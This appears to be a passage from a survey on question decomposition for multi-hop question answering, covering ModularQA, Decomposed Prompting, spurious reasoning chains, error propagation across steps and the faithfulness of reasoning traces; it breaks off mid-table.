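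The rules produced hints for 89 percent of the questions and led to chains with the right final answer for 50 percent of them, so at most half of the questions contributed to the training data. The trained generator still produced decompositions for all questions, and 81 percent of these led to the right answer. It had learned patterns that carry over to questions where the rules failed. The criterion was also looser, since a training chain must match the expected answer at every step, while the 81 percent includes every chain with the right final answer, even any that reached it by accident.

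How much do the hand-written rules contribute? Khot and colleagues later tried to do without them on CommaQA, their synthetic benchmark. They sampled sub-questions by brute force, favouring those that shared words with the complex question, and trained a generator on every chain that reached the right answer:

| Training data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) | Numeric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search, 5 samples per step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
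| Brute-force search, 10 samples per step | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct decompositions | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the implicit part, the search found no chain that led to the right answer. Drawing twenty samples per step raised accuracy on the explicit part to about 100 percent and took roughly 700,000 calls to the sub-models, but even 2 million calls did not improve accuracy on the other two parts. CommaQA has more operations and longer chains than ModularQA, so a search without hints would probably do somewhat better on DROP. Still, the result suggests that the rules for the five question types provide much of the guidance that human annotators provide elsewhere.

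### Right answers from wrong chains

Several pairs of numbers in a passage can have the same difference. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, give an example from DROP. In an American football game, Rob Bironas kicks field goals of 37, 37, 40 and 25 yards, John Carney kicks one of 36 yards, and one of the touchdown passes covers 41 yards. The question is how many yards longer Bironas's longest field goal was than Carney's only one. The right calculation is 40 − 36 = 4, but subtracting a 37-yard field goal from the 41-yard touchdown pass also gives 4.

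ModularQA would never train on this question, because its rules exclude difference questions that contain the word "longest". Without this rule, the filters would treat the following chains differently from one another. The complex question has 15 different words. The sub-questions are invented, and each has a correct answer in the published extract of the passage.

| Sub-questions before the subtraction | New | Uncovered | Sum | Result |
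|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many yards was Bironas's longest field goal? (40) How many yards was John Carney's field goal? (36) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | kept |
| How many yards was the touchdown pass from Young to Williams? (41) How many yards was Bironas's first field goal? (37) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.73 | rejected |
| How many yards was the longest touchdown pass? (41) How many yards was Rob Bironas's first field goal? (37) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 | rejected |
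| How many yards was the longest touchdown pass? (41) How many yards was Rob Bironas's field goal just before John Carney's? (37) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 | kept |

The check against the sub-models catches none of the wrong chains, because every sub-answer is correct and every subtraction gives 4. The test for unused answers doesn't catch them either, because the calculator uses both numbers. The second chain fails because it strays too far from the wording of the complex question. The third stays below both separate limits and fails only the limit on the sum. The last chain passes every test and has fewer uncovered words than the correct chain, which leaves out Bironas's first name. Word overlap measures whether a chain mentions the right things, and this chain mentions both kickers but subtracts the wrong numbers. The exclusion of "longest" would remove it, but would also remove the correct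 chain.

Such coincidences are common. For DROP questions with numerical answers, Min and colleagues counted the equations that combine two numbers with one operation and give the right answer. They found an average of 8.2 per question and a median of 3. If one of these equations is correct, a typical question also has two that give the right answer by accident. ModularQA is left with fewer because it doesn't use addition and filters the candidates afterwards.

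These examples are harmful because of what a model learns from them. *From Language to Programs* (2017) describes a similar problem in a system that turns instructions into programs that move people and objects. In its example, the instruction mentions a man in a yellow hat, but the program selects a person by his red shirt. If the man wears both, the result is right, and the model learns that "yellow hat" means a red shirt. A large training set partly offsets such accidents, because they vary from passage to passage while the correct pattern recurs.

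ModularQA's scores are consistent with accidental chains hurting its performance somewhat. On the DROP subset, its F1 is 96.6 for complementation, 85.2 for difference, and 81.0 for comparison. Few numbers can produce the right complementation answer by chance, while any two unequal numbers can produce the right comparison answer. Three scores can't establish the cause, though, and complementation could also score higher because it needs one step fewer than the other types.

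Training on a single chain per question can reduce the damage. Hard EM, the method of Min and colleagues, repeatedly trains the model on the candidate solution to which it currently assigns the highest probability. Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, add a second model that reconstructs the question from each candidate, and they train on the candidate that gives the best reconstruction. A question about two field goals should be hard to reconstruct from a subtraction involving a touchdown pass, even if the chain's wording overlaps with the question's. On DROP questions with numerical answers, Shao and colleagues measured an F1 of 55.6 for a method that accepts any mixture of candidates, 68.7 for hard EM, and 70.3 for their own method. Most of the gain comes from training on one candidate. ModularQA keeps up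 to 50 chains, so it might have benefited from a stricter choice.

Another remedy is to test the same program on several inputs. In a task where people judged statements about images as true or false, each statement appeared with four images. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) notes that a program that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about one image but only a 1 in 16 chance of being right about all four. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) instead favours programs that treat the same phrase the same way across related statements. Together with a better-designed programming language, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the best earlier result on a similar task. Neither approach transfers directly to DROP, where each question belongs to one passage.

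The problem persists when current language models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many lines of reasoning and is rewarded for those that reach the right answer. *FAPO* (2025) reports that flawed reasoning with correct answers persists throughout such training. This flawed reasoning speeds up learning at first, when the model can rarely solve a problem properly, but may hold it back later. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding answers alone still favours correct reasoning, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. That condition seems likely to hold for long calculations, but less so for questions with two possible answers, where flawed reasoning succeeds about half the time.

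### What other forms of supervision cost

DecompRC, the earlier HotpotQA system, uses very few human labels. Min and colleagues had annotators mark 200 questions that involve a bridge entity and 200 that combine two separate conditions. The annotators needed individual tutorials, but for each question they only had to click on two or three words that show where to split it, and they could then see the sub-questions that a program built from the pieces. Comparison questions required no annotation because hand-written rules cover them with ten operations.

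The resulting sub-questions stay close to the original wording and are often ungrammatical, as in "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" This barely reduces accuracy on HotpotQA. On a sample of 50 questions, DecompRC scored 69.4 F1 with a splitter trained on 400 examples, and 70.8 with sub-questions that people had written freely. But a system that can only rearrange a question's words cannot add a step that the question leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a question about which country a mountain called the Selun is in. One paragraph places the mountain in the canton of St. Gallen and another places the canton in Switzerland, but the question doesn't mention a canton, so the system can't split it into those two steps.

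BREAK, by contrast, uses decompositions written by crowdworkers. Wolfson and colleagues paid $0.40 per decomposition, or about $34,000 for all 83,978, not counting the cost of selecting workers and having experts check more than 9,000 annotations. Only 64 workers qualified. In a sample of 500 decompositions, 97.4 percent were judged correct. A typical decomposition reads "Return touchdowns" and then "Return the number of #1", where "#1" stands for the result of the first step. The second step is a counting operation, which ModularQA cannot perform.

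The workers saw the question but not the passage, image or database it was about, and could use only words from the question, their inflections and 66 function words, so they could not have written "start to take a dip". Anyone who wants to use a step such as "Return which is the lowest of #1, #2" has to build a component for it, because the decompositions aren't written for any particular sub-model. As *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes, BREAK also doesn't contain answers to the intermediate steps, so a developer cannot directly check which step went wrong. Even with all this data, the model that Wolfson and colleagues trained to decompose new questions was right only 54 percent of the time.

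Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, use no labelled decompositions and no rules for question types. They collected 10.1 million simple questions, mostly from web pages, and matched each complex question with two of them. The method represents every question as a vector, a list of numbers that places questions with similar words close together, and looks for the pair with the highest value of

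similarity(q, s₁) + similarity(q, s₂) − similarity(s₁, s₂)

where q is the complex question and s₁ and s₂ are the simple ones. The last term prevents the method from picking two versions of the same question. These pairs are rough, so the researchers used them only as examples of what decompositions look like. They trained a model to turn complex questions into decompositions and back again, without relying on the original matches.

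The model of Perez and colleagues writes more fluent sub-questions than DecompRC. An automatic classifier judged 60.9 percent of its sub-questions well formed, compared with 32.6 percent of DecompRC's. For a question about whether Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier are from the same country, DecompRC produced "Is Coldplay from which country?" The model of Perez and colleagues produced "What country is Pierre Bouvier from?", but also "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" Its sub-questions are still not a plan for answering the question, because the system always writes exactly two and writes both before answering either, so the second cannot contain the answer to the first.

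A separate model therefore has to produce the final answer from the original question and paragraphs, with the sub-questions and the sentences containing their answers as additional input. Perez and colleagues tested which of these additions help on HotpotQA:

| Additional input | F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 77.0 |
| sub-questions only | 76.9 |
| sub-questions and answer sentences | 80.1 |
| answer sentences only | 80.2 |

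The sub-questions help find useful sentences, but once the final model has those sentences, it does equally well without the sub-questions. In ModularQA, by contrast, the last sub-question determines the output, so its wording matters much more.

Language models have since made human-quality decompositions cheaper. For *Panini* (2026), GPT-5 decomposed training questions from MuSiQue, and people removed the decompositions that were wrong, redundant or too detailed. The remaining 1,780 were enough to train a decomposer based on a much smaller model. Other recent systems learn from final answers. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a decomposer on question-answer pairs to avoid the cost of annotation, and *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar for questions about images. The latter's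 reward depends only on the format and the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right answer by accident gets the same reward as a sound one.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) adds rewards that resemble ModularQA's filters. It trains a model to split a factual claim into questions whose answers show whether the claim is true. Its seven rewards include one for coverage, comparable to the limit on uncovered words, and one for necessity, comparable to the ban on unused answers. About 5,000 claims were enough to train the model. A larger language model scores five of the seven rewards, so those scores can reflect meaning as well as shared words. This judge accounts for most of the training cost, and the decomposer can learn the judge's systematic errors.

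## Prompted language models as decomposers, and how errors travel between steps

ModularQA's generator learned from automatically built training data, and every new type of question needed another hand-written rule. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the training data and the rules with a prompt, the text given to a language model. The prompt contains a few worked decompositions followed by the new question, and the model continues the pattern by decomposing that question. For questions that require searching Wikipedia, the researchers wrote decompositions for only 20 training questions and put 15 of them in each prompt.

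ModularQA had to learn to write questions that its existing sub-models could answer. With prompts, a developer can instead choose a sensible decomposition first and then build a sub-model for each kind of step. Decomposed Prompting also uses greedy decoding rather than searching over many possible chains, although greedy decoding had lowered ModularQA's score by almost a third.

### Decomposed Prompting step by step

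The decomposer prompt shows which sub-questions to ask and where to send them, but not how to answer them. Each sub-question goes to a sub-task handler, which is this method's term for a sub-model. A handler is usually the same language model with a different prompt, one that contains examples of a single simple task. A small program called the controller passes text back and forth. In one of the simplest examples from Khot and colleagues, the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with spaces:

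| Step | Sub-question | Handler | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | split | Jack, Ryan |
| 2 | For each word: what is its first letter? | letter position | J, R |
| 3 | Join the letters with spaces | merge | J R |

The loop is the same as ModularQA's, including the end marker after the last step.

A handler can itself be a decomposer. GPT-3, the language model in these experiments, was unreliable at finding the letter at a given position in a word, even when given many examples. The letter handler therefore uses the split handler again to write the word out as a numbered list of letters, then has another handler pick the right entry. This makes each step easy but requires more calls to the model. "Jack Ryan" needs 16 calls if each sub-question, answer and end marker takes one.

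Khot and colleagues tested whether the separation itself helps, or only the smaller steps, by comparing the method with chain of thought, in which a language model writes step-by-step reasoning before its answer, all in one context. One version of the chain-of-thought prompt spelled out the same small steps but still did worse than Decomposed Prompting. The gap widened as the number of words grew from three to five, while Decomposed Prompting stayed close to 100 percent. Both methods produced the same kind of mistakes, such as giving "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but the mistakes were less frequent with separate prompts. All the errors that the researchers found in Decomposed Prompting on this task came from the handlers, not the decomposer. GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so separate prompts also left room for more examples, though this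 advantage matters less for current models.

The decomposer can also call itself. To reverse the list "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", it splits the list into halves, reverses each half, and joins the results in the opposite order. If a half is still too long, it splits that half again, until the pieces are short enough for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. With this recursion, a weaker version of GPT-3 came close to a stronger one on longer lists.

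Because handlers exchange only text, a developer can replace one without changing the others. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, the handler searches a document collection with an ordinary search program before answering each sub-question. It returns "Mack Rides" for the manufacturer and then "Germany" for that company's country. The language model is then given the original question and all the retrieved paragraphs and generates the final answer, so an error in the second sub-answer doesn't necessarily carry over. On MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, this design did better than a single search with the complex question. On HotpotQA, the two methods performed about equally with the larger of two language models.

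A language model can also replace a program. Chain-of-thought systems for arithmetic often extract the result with a program that looks for the words "answer is". Khot and colleagues used GPT-3 for this step instead, which raised accuracy from 78 to 95 percent on one set of arithmetic problems and from 36 to 50.6 percent on another. Many of the reasoning texts had evidently contained the right number in a form the program did not recognise.

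### Who answers a step, and what that step can see

In Self-Ask, which Ofir Press and others proposed in 2022, a language model asks itself follow-up questions and answers them before it answers the main question, as *Reasoning in Trees* describes. The model writes all of this in one running text. Successive Prompting, proposed the same year by Dheeru Dua and others, uses one prompt to write sub-questions and another to answer them in turn. Decomposed Prompting goes further and allows a separate prompt or program for each kind of sub-question.

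| Method | Who answers a sub-question | What the answering step works from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | the model that asked it | the complex question and everything written so far |
| Successive Prompting | a second prompt or model | the sub-question, under a prompt for answering |
| Decomposed Prompting | the handler named by the decomposer | the sub-question with earlier answers filled in, plus any text the handler retrieves |

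In a shared context, a model can use a detail from an earlier passage that the sub-question omits. It can also be distracted by that passage, or answer from the complex question and ignore the sub-answers. A separate handler avoids these problems but fails if the sub-question omits something it needs, as happened when a ModularQA sub-question about Killgrew's marriage didn't mention Catherine. Factored decomposition, discussed later in connection with faithfulness, relies on the same separation.

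Finding the right passage at some point is therefore not enough to answer correctly. *Hi-Q* reports that Self-Ask, combined with a retrieval program, found slightly more of the necessary passages than Hi-Q did (89.6 against 88.4 percent, averaged over three datasets), but its exact-match score was only 35.7 percent, against 57.9 percent for Hi-Q. Self-Ask also retrieved about a third more documents, which gave the model more irrelevant text to read, and the retrieval measure does not record whether a passage was available at the step that needed it.

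*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) presents DER-RAG, a system that tries to give each step the name it needs. A language model first decides whether the complex question is a comparison. If it is, as with "Who is older, A or B?", the system writes all the sub-questions together, because the question already names both people. Otherwise, it writes them one at a time and inserts each answer into the next sub-question. For the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, this means asking about Andrew Wood by name instead of "him". When sub-questions are written together, a wrong answer to one can't put a wrong name into another, because none contains another's answer.

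The retrieved evidence can still leave out the name. DER-RAG retrieves single sentences, such as one stating that "he" won an Academy Award at a 1990 ceremony. Without the preceding sentence, a reader cannot tell that "he" is Daniel Day-Lewis. When Lee and Lim put the main subject of the source passage in front of each sentence, without changing which sentences were retrieved, exact match rose by 9.2 points on MuSiQue, 9.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.2 on HotpotQA.

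### Questions with dozens of intermediate answers

Some questions need far more than two or three facts. For example, finding out whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader requires information from 719 Wikipedia pages. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,315 such questions in a benchmark called MoNaCo and answered them with a combination of people and programs. Workers wrote decompositions in the format of BREAK, the earlier dataset of human-written decompositions. A program called the execution engine then turned steps that look up facts into questions for other workers, and steps that filter, count, group or compare into Python programs.

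When a step returns a list, the engine generates a new question for each item. In one example, the first step returns a list of French kings, beginning with Henry IV and Louis XIII, and the engine inserts each name into the next step. MoNaCo questions average 5.1 steps, which expand into an average of 66.5 intermediate questions (median 23). The engine has 31 operations, compared with three in ModularQA's calculator.

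ModularQA divides the work in a similar way between its span extractor and its calculator. BREAK provided decompositions but no way to execute them, which MoNaCo's engine supplies. But people answered MoNaCo's lookup questions, so the dataset shows that such a plan can be executed, but not that a language model could do so reliably. To guard against human mistakes, MoNaCo required two workers to produce sufficiently similar lists for each list question, and sent the question to another worker if they disagreed.

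### A simple formula and where it fails

Suppose that a chain has n steps, that each step is right with probability p, and that errors at different steps are independent. If every step must be right, the probability that the whole chain is right is

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and three steps, P = 0.9³ = 0.73. A chain of ten such steps would be right only 35 percent of the time. Errors compound even more on MoNaCo, where the median question has 23 intermediate answers. If each intermediate answer were right 99 percent of the time, the median question would come out right 79 percent of the time, and one with 66 intermediate answers only about half the time.

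Some errors, however, do not affect the answer. In ModularQA's question about which ancestral group is smaller, the Italian share is 6.1 percent and the Irish share is 12.2 percent. If the extractor copied 11.2 for the Irish, the answer would still be "Italian". By contrast, when a question requires subtracting one year from another, an error in either year changes the result unless the other year is wrong by the same amount. Many MoNaCo questions compare or count large groups, so one wrong party leader among hundreds may make no difference.

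A later step can also correct an earlier error, or reach the right answer by luck. Let r be the probability that a step's answer is right even though the previous one was wrong, and let aᵢ be the probability that the answer is right after step i. Then

aᵢ = p × aᵢ₋₁ + r × (1 − aᵢ₋₁), with a₀ = 1

If r = 0, this is the simple formula again. With p = 0.9, even a moderate r makes a large difference:

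| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, accuracy levels off at about 0.83 no matter how long the chain becomes.

Independence is also doubtful, because the same model often answers every step and some questions are harder than others throughout. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.8. The average step is still right 90 percent of the time, but three-step chains succeed in (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 76 percent of cases, instead of the 73 percent predicted under independence, because errors cluster on the same questions and so affect fewer chains. The success rate is lower than the formula predicts if n leaves out the steps of writing the plan and combining the sub-answers.

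### Omanic's step-by-step scores

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that allows a direct check. Each of its 967 test questions has four sub-questions with known answers, which human annotators verified. One question asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 candidates. The answers to the four sub-questions are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933.

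The table shows the accuracy of three commercial models on each step and on the whole question, always with four answer options. The product column is the product of the four step scores, as in the simple formula but with a different p for each step.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
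| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

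The product is a fair approximation, but it is 0.4 to 7.5 points too low in all six cases. A single value of p would hide the main pattern, which is that the last step is much harder than the others. In the *Candida* example, that step requires a subtraction and knowledge of when Irish parties were founded. Each sub-question comes with answers from the preceding steps. If these are the models' own answers, the later scores already include some inherited errors, and the product counts those errors twice.

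The answer options explain part of the difference. A model that has gone wrong still has a one in four chance of guessing correctly, and the options can reveal the answer to an earlier step. All four options for the *Candida* question are Irish parties, so a model that doesn't know Shaw's nationality can infer it from them. Without options, GPT-5.4 answered only 22.9 percent of the questions with an exact match, although this stricter measure also marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently.

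Gu and colleagues also measured how much errors in earlier answers affect later steps. They gave each step either the correct earlier answers or the model's own, and averaged the results over several models. For direct answers, the error rate at the fourth step was 28.3 percent with correct earlier answers and 33.0 percent with the model's own. Inherited errors therefore added only 4.7 points, and most of the errors came from the step itself.

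This second procedure resembles a modular system, because the fourth answer is the output of the whole chain. That answer was right 67 percent of the time. Using the average scores of the three models above for the first three steps, the simple formula would predict about 48 percent. For the formula to give 67 percent, r would have to be nearly 0.6, which would mean that more than half of the chains with an earlier error still ended correctly. This estimate is rough, since the averages may not cover exactly the same models and the answer options make recovery easier. The benchmark also supplied correct sub-questions, so the figure leaves out decomposition errors.

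Models can also answer every sub-question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. When they answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got the whole question right only about 60 percent of the time if they answered it directly, without writing out the steps. Chain of thought raised this by 21.9 points. On questions with three wrong sub-answers, it made almost no difference, lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. Writing out the steps mainly helped the models combine facts they already had.

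### When a sub-answer is final

How easily a chain recovers from an error depends on what the system does with each sub-answer. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) plans all its sub-questions at the start, with placeholders for earlier answers, as in "Where was #1 born?" A separate agent, here a language model that can run up to two searches, answers each one. The agent sees the complex question, its own sub-question, and the earlier sub-questions and sub-answers, but not the evidence behind them. No later step can revise its answer. A wrong name therefore reaches every sub-question that depends on it, and the later agents don't see the passages that might expose the mistake.

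Hi-Q first tries to answer the complex question without splitting it. If the retrieved passages don't support an answer, the system marks the question "unresolved" and splits it into two parts, the second of which depends on the first. It uses another prompt to check that the two parts together are equivalent to the original question, then treats each part the same way, up to four levels deep. If the first part remains unresolved, the system keeps the evidence it found and continues with the second. It uses a final prompt to combine the results, and can choose between several candidate answers by how well they fit the other results.

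The "unresolved" option is useful because withholding a supported answer usually does less harm than accepting an unsupported one. A system that withholds an answer it could have given usually just splits the question unnecessarily. In a test on 300 questions, splitting every question regardless of the evidence lowered exact match by 3.4 points. If the system accepts an unsupported answer, later steps may build on it. The system withheld answers to 11 of 100 answerable questions and accepted an answer to 1 of 50 questions that the researchers had made unanswerable. With only 50 questions, the true rate of false acceptance could still be around 10 percent.

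*Hi-Q* concludes that early decomposition errors rarely reach the final answer. It infers this indirectly from the small gain from voting over several decompositions, which was 1.6 points of exact match on MuSiQue with three different first splits. But voting corrects only errors that differ between attempts, so if the model makes the same mistake after all three splits, voting won't correct it. The test also concerns the first split, not wrong sub-answers that the system has accepted as resolved.

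The table below shows results for GRASP and Hi-Q by number of steps. Both used the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions and the same 11,656 passages. The GRASP scores combine the results that Jenkins and colleagues published for plans with the right and the wrong number of steps. The third column gives the scores predicted by the simple formula, with p chosen to fit the two-step questions.

| Steps needed | GRASP, exact match (%) | Simple formula (%) | Hi-Q, F1 (%) |
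|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 39.2 |

GRASP's accuracy declines more slowly than the formula predicts, even though GRASP cannot revise a sub-answer. One reason is that some failures are unrelated to the number of steps. Another is that an imperfect plan often still leads to the right answer. GRASP answered 43.3 percent of the questions correctly when it planned the wrong number of steps, compared with 52.1 percent when it planned the right number.

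More surprisingly, both systems lose about 39 percent of their score between two-step and four-step questions. The scores are not directly comparable, because GRASP used Gemini 3 Flash and Hi-Q used the older GPT-4o-mini, and F1 gives partial credit. Still, Hi-Q's scores would probably fall less steeply if the "unresolved" option stopped most errors from spreading. Overall accuracy is easier to compare when both systems use Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters. With those models, Hi-Q reached 43.4 percent exact match and GRASP 36.1. The systems also search differently, so the "unresolved" option may account for only part of that difference.

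GRASP's errors suggest what such an option would miss. Jenkins and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and traced each one to its origin:

| Origin of the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| An agent drew the wrong conclusion from sufficient evidence | 23 |
| The plan was wrong | 13 |
| Retrieval missed a fact or followed the wrong lead | 8 |
| The dataset itself was at fault | 6 |

An agent that could return "unresolved" might have avoided some of the eight retrieval failures. It would probably not have avoided most of the 23 errors of judgement, because in those cases the agent had the evidence and accepted an answer. Some agents chose the most prominent of several candidates, and others relied on the model's memory instead of the passage. The two papers' conclusions are therefore compatible, since returning "unresolved" keeps errors caused by missing evidence from spreading, but neither system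 stops a confident misreading.

*Reasoning in Trees* addresses misreadings by voting. Its system generates five decompositions and keeps one with the most common shape, measured by depth and number of sub-questions. It also generates five answers to each sub-question and keeps the most frequent. If there isn't enough evidence to answer a sub-question, the system returns "None" and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 64.9 percent F1 on three datasets, seven points more than the best competitor. The vote on shape is a crude check because two decompositions can have the same shape but contain sub-questions about different facts.

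How a system combines the sub-answers also affects its accuracy. *Hi-Q* compared two versions of a system on 400 purpose-built questions that each need between two and five facts. Both versions used the same correct plan, searches and method of reading. The version that combined the sub-answers two at a time reached 98.5 percent exact match, while the version that combined them all at once reached 71.0 percent. Errors carried over from earlier steps can't explain this 27.5-point gap, so it arose when the sub-answers were combined.

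### Errors that reach one agent or all of them

The studies above examined errors that arose on their own, whereas Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors deliberately in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They tested three Qwen models on HotpotQA questions, using systems of several agents that exchange messages, for example by working in sequence, debating or voting. They gave a false statement either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent. Averaged over six arrangements of agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when every agent reading the shared input received the statement, and by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did.

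If only one agent receives the false statement, the others can outvote it or ignore its message, but if all of them receive it, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. The loss of accuracy also depends on how the agents are arranged. When all agents received a factual error, accuracy with the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

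These results do not transfer directly to question decomposition, where each step usually has a different task, so a majority vote across steps cannot correct a wrong answer. GRASP's chain has only one answer to "Where was #1 born?", and the next agent depends on it. The finding about shared input is more relevant, because a false date in a passage affects every sub-question that relies on it, and sampling more decompositions of the same question will not help.

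Yu and colleagues also replaced the simple formula with a model of how strongly each agent passes an error on. They estimated this for each agent by using another language model to score how far a message had changed, then combined the estimates along the paths that messages take. If each agent's effect were a single number, for example, three agents in a row that each pass on half of an error would leave one eighth of it. The predictions ranked experimental conditions by their sensitivity to errors with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85. A method that predicted the final effect from the initial error, without following the messages, reached 0.36 to 0.58.

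The same approach helped find the source of a fault. The researchers disabled one agent, then tried to identify it from changes in the agents' outputs. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct in 43 percent of cases. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77 percent. The most obvious error in a sequence of messages is often caused by an earlier, smaller one.

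## What the trace explains and what it leaves out

Khot and colleagues call ModularQA's sub-questions and sub-answers "a faithful natural language explanation of the model's reasoning". They report no experiment that tests this claim, so it rests on the system's design. Each sub-model receives only a sub-question and the passage, and the system outputs the last sub-answer as its final answer.

### What the design guarantees

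The span extractor never receives the complex question, so it cannot infer an answer directly from that question's wording. It doesn't receive earlier sub-answers either, unless the generator has written them into the sub-question. When a trace ends with `diff(2003, 2002)`, the calculator's result of 1 depends only on those two numbers.

Anyone who has the sub-models can rerun a trace's sub-questions and get the same output, because the sub-models always return their most likely answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this kind, called fidelity, for explanations that can themselves produce decisions. Those decisions should match the model's. ModularQA's traces pass this test by construction, but most explanations can't be tested this way. For example, a black-box model for HotpotQA can point to supporting sentences, but nobody can run a list of sentences to get an answer.

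Running the whole system again may produce a different trace, because the generator samples its sub-questions at random. Jacovi and Goldberg found an assumption behind existing tests which implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. ModularQA would fail by that rule whenever two runs reached the same answer through different chains. But the two runs did compute the answer differently, so accurate traces should differ too.

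The guarantee therefore covers which component answered which sub-question and where the output came from. It does not cover why the generator produced a sub-question, how the extractor answered it, how the system chose among competing chains, or how each displayed step affected the output.

### Why the generator asked this question

The next-question generator is a neural network with 406 million parameters, and the trace contains only what it wrote. One of the published traces answers the question of whether Holland's Magazine and Moondance both began in 1996:

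| Sub-question | Sub-answer |
|---|---|
| When did Holland's Magazine begin? | 1876 |
| When did Moondance begin? | 1996 |
| if_then(1876 ≠ 1996, no, yes) | no |

The answer is right, but the trace doesn't show where the generator got the 1996 in the last step, and the source affects which other questions the same procedure would get wrong. The generator may have copied the year from the complex question. The calculator would then have tested only Holland's Magazine, and the procedure would wrongly return "yes" if Holland's Magazine had begun in 1996 and Moondance in 2000. Or the generator may have copied the second sub-answer, which is more likely because the training rules build comparisons from one date in each paragraph. The calculator would then have tested whether both began in the same year, and the procedure would wrongly return "yes" if both had begun in 1990.

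A defender of the faithfulness claim can reply that readers can check an answer without knowing the generator's reasons. People accept a mathematical proof without knowing how its author thought of it, and a careful reader can see that a single comparison is not enough here, wherever the number came from. This is a good reply for checking one answer at a time, but it is less helpful for predicting when the system will fail next. The trace for the question about Killgrew's marriage shows that the generator left out Catherine, but not which names it will leave out of other questions.

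### How the span extractor found its answer

Khot and colleagues treat the sub-models as black boxes, which lets them use any existing model or program. Treating the calculator this way hardly matters, because its rules are short and public. The span extractor, however, is a large neural network, and the trace records only the question it receives and the answer it returns.

It might, for instance, match on answer type, returning a date for any question that begins with "when" and a person for any that begins with "who". The published sentence about the services sector contains two years, 2002 and 2003. An extractor that picked one of them at random would give the correct answer, "2002", to the question about the start of the dip half the time. In another published trace, the question "How many children's books has Tony Robinson written?" receives the answer "sixteen". If the passage mentions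 only one number of children's books, an extractor could return it whatever name the question contained. Khot and colleagues did not test for type matching, so it is only a possibility here.

The choice of training data partly answers this concern, because an extractor that merely matched types would get many of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 wrong. It also helps that the black box now has a smaller task. A user can check an answer to "When did Moondance begin?" against a paragraph much faster than an answer to a question that combines several facts. Any explanation has to stop at some level of detail, and a claim about a single fact is a reasonable place to stop if the reader has the passage.

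The extractor's errors are also fairly easy to count. In the sample of 30 wrong answers on DROP, the extractor caused six: three incorrect answers, two missing answers, and one partial answer. The calculator caused another four because it could not read ranges of years such as 1683-99. But counting wrong answers does not measure how often the extractor gave a right answer for a bad reason.

### The chains that the reader does not see

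The chain scorer, itself a neural network, largely decides which of the chains in ModularQA's search becomes the trace. Khot and colleagues measured how much the scorer contributes by removing it and ranking chains only by how many new words they introduce:

| Questions | F1 with the chain scorer | F1 without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, complementation | 96.6 | 95.8 | 0.8 |
| DROP, difference | 85.2 | 82.5 | 2.7 |
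| DROP, comparison | 81.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 |
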